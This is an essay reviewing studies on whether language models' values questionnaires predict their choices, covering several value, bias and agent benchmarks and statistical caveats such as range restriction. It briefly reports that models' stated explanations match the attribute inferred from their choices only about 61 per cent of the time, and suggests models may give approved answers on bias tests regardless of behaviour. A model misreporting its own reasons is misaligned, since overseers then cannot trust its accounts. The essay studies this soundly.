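*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared questionnaire answers with choices in 3,000 situations from Reddit, covering work, money, education, relationships and ethics. Two models wrote a possible action for each of Schwartz's ten values in each situation, and the researchers arranged these into 15,000 four-option questions. In one question, a mother learns that her three-year-old is about to meet his father's new girlfriend, although the parents had agreed to discuss this first. She could insist on being consulted, suggest a meeting to clarify the agreement, focus on the boy's fun or remind her ex-partner of the family's traditions.

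Ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, answered these questions and a standard 40-item values questionnaire. So did 55 Americans, each with far fewer situations, and 47 of them passed the attention checks. The researchers compared each respondent's questionnaire scores on ten values with how often the respondent chose the action for each value. The correlation averaged 0.32 for the models and was 0.41 for people.

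Both correlations are imprecise because each is calculated across only ten values. The 95 per cent intervals are roughly −0.39 to 0.79 for the correlation of 0.32 and −0.30 to 0.83 for the correlation of 0.41, so the difference between models and people could easily be due to chance. The human figure also seems to compare the group's average questionnaire scores with its average choices. If so, it measures how well the group's stated priorities match its decisions, not how well one person's answers predict that person's actions.

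Ignorance of the values doesn't explain the weak correlation. The researchers named a value and asked four of the models which action best expressed it. The models chose correctly 88.7 per cent of the time, and accuracy fell by only a few points when they had to answer as someone who held that value. They could evidently act on a value when told to, but their questionnaire ratings poorly predicted what they chose without such an instruction.

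The quality of the options may influence respondents' choices more than their values do. Suggesting a meeting is sensible advice for the mother, regardless of how one feels about tradition or power. If the actions written for some values were generally better advice, respondents would choose them whatever their own priorities. This would also explain why the models' average choices correlated with people's at 0.99.

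### When models hardly differ

The ten models also made nearly identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair, so there were almost no differences between their decisions for a score to predict.

To see why, divide each model's ten choice frequencies into a pattern that all the models share and deviations peculiar to that model. If the deviations are unrelated and similar in size, then:

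correlation between two models = shared variance / (shared variance + peculiar variance)

A correlation of 0.99 leaves 1 per cent of the variance for differences between models. Suppose the ten frequencies have a standard deviation of five percentage points. On any one value, the models would then differ by a standard deviation of only about half a point, because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. A questionnaire that ranked all ten models perfectly on benevolence might be predicting whether a model chooses the benevolent action 15 or 15.5 per cent of the time. (A correlation does miss one kind of difference, since two models can favour the same values but one can do so more strongly.)

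The average of 0.32 describes how well values and choices match within each model, so it can't show whether the questionnaire ranks models correctly. The models also gave similar questionnaire answers, so the average is close to measuring one match ten times rather than ten independent matches.

Alignment scores have the same problem on the other side of the comparison. Liu and colleagues found that Llama 3, Qwen2.5, GPT-4 and two DeepSeek models scored close behind GPT-5 on WVS questions, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Aya-23-35B scored lower. When a predictor varies less, its correlation with an outcome usually shrinks. Statisticians call this range restriction, and the usual formula is:

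restricted correlation = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Suppose survey scores have a correlation of 0.6 with behaviour across a varied set of models. In a narrower set, where the scores are spread only a fifth as widely, the correlation would fall to about 0.15. A researcher would need about 350 models for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. A survey score could therefore distinguish old models from new ones but be almost useless for choosing between current ones.

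There may be more to predict on individual questions, because averages over thousands of situations hide disagreements between models. Taubenfeld and colleagues collected one reply from each of ten models to each dilemma. Even on dilemmas that split people evenly, an average of at least 83 per cent of the models gave the same advice, compared with about 62 per cent if each model had chosen by coin toss. So one or two of the ten models typically dissented. An opinion survey might help predict which ones, if its questions were specific enough.

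### What standard is fair?

People's questionnaire answers don't predict their behaviour perfectly, so it would be unreasonable to demand that models' answers do. Squaring the correlations from *Knowing But Not Doing* shows that questionnaire answers account for about 17 per cent of the variance in people's choices and 10 per cent in models'. If social scientists find questionnaires useful despite this loose link with conduct, the models' correlation of 0.32 is not by itself a reason to reject questionnaires for models.

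*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), however, found that models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality had only weak positive or even negative correlations with measures of their behaviour. It contrasts this with earlier studies that linked people's scores on such tests to what they did.

Questionnaires also have advantages with people that they lack with models. People differ a great deal, so even a weak predictor can separate some of them. In Huang and colleagues' study, the correlation between two people's values ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of that range is noise, because each person saw any given value only about 43 times and gave the same answer to a repeated question only 69.4 per cent of the time. But people would have to be far more alike than these figures suggest to be as similar to one another as the ten models are.

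Watching how thousands of people handle quarrels with their relatives would be slow and intrusive, so a questionnaire that predicts their behaviour loosely can be worthwhile. But a researcher who wants to know what advice a model gives can ask it for advice. Taubenfeld and colleagues spent about $1,000 on API access for their whole project, although they ran some smaller models on their own hardware. The fair standard for a survey of models is therefore whether it predicts their behaviour better than a modest sample of that behaviour would.

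In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026), language models' past choices supported good predictions of new ones even when the models' own explanations were unreliable. The models chose between two drugs, policies or software products that differed in four attributes, such as safety and efficacy. A simple statistical model fitted to past choices correctly predicted 80.4 per cent of new ones. The attribute a language model named as most important matched the one inferred from its choices only about 61 per cent of the time. The two percentages have different chance levels, and the inferred attribute is itself an estimate.

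### From traits and values to opinions

These results apply only partly to opinion scores, because a Big Five score describes a very general tendency, while a survey question can be about the exact issue on which a user wants advice. An answer on assisted dying may well predict advice about assisted dying better than an agreeableness rating predicts sycophancy. The study of self-ratings and advice makes this somewhat less likely, because its statements and scenarios also matched closely.

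The tests of sexism and racism are closer in subject to opinion surveys, but they also predicted behaviour poorly. They may be a special case, since developers have strong reasons to train models to reject prejudiced statements. A model could then give the approved answer to every test question even if its behaviour varied. This may be less of a problem for questions about taxes or trade.

An alignment score is less directly related to advice than any of these measures. It does not show which way a model disagrees with people, so two models with the same score could lean opposite ways on abortion and therefore recommend different clinics to a woman with an unwanted pregnancy. To test the link that Kour and colleagues suspect, a researcher would need each model's answers about abortion, many realistic requests for help, and models that differ in both their answers and the help they give.

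### Actions with tools

The Reddit scenarios and requests for advice are still written questions, so they can test whether a model recommends confronting a colleague, but not whether it would e-mail that colleague itself. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing action. It has 394 simulated environments in which an agent can use tools to look up and change records, and 4,335 tasks that each contain an unstated conflict between two values. Another model scores the agent's whole sequence of actions for signs of each value.

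Dong and colleagues gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as agent tasks, using two sets of values. The models' priorities differed greatly between the two formats. Tool use may not be the only reason for the difference, because an agent also has to discover a conflict that the multiple-choice options make obvious. But a deployed agent would also have to discover such conflicts, so multiple-choice answers would be a misleading guide to its priorities.

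The 14 models in the main experiment again resembled one another. For example, all of them ranked privacy in the bottom two of a list of everyday values. Changing the scaffold altered the agents' priorities, and adding instructions called "skills" altered them more. Two companies using the same model could therefore have agents with different priorities, even though a survey of the model would produce the same score for both.

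An agent's surroundings also affect its choices. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) reports that web agents followed the values researchers explicitly gave them but remained highly sensitive to whatever stood out on the page. Even an accurate measure of an agent's values would therefore not fully predict its choices, because some would depend on the website's design.
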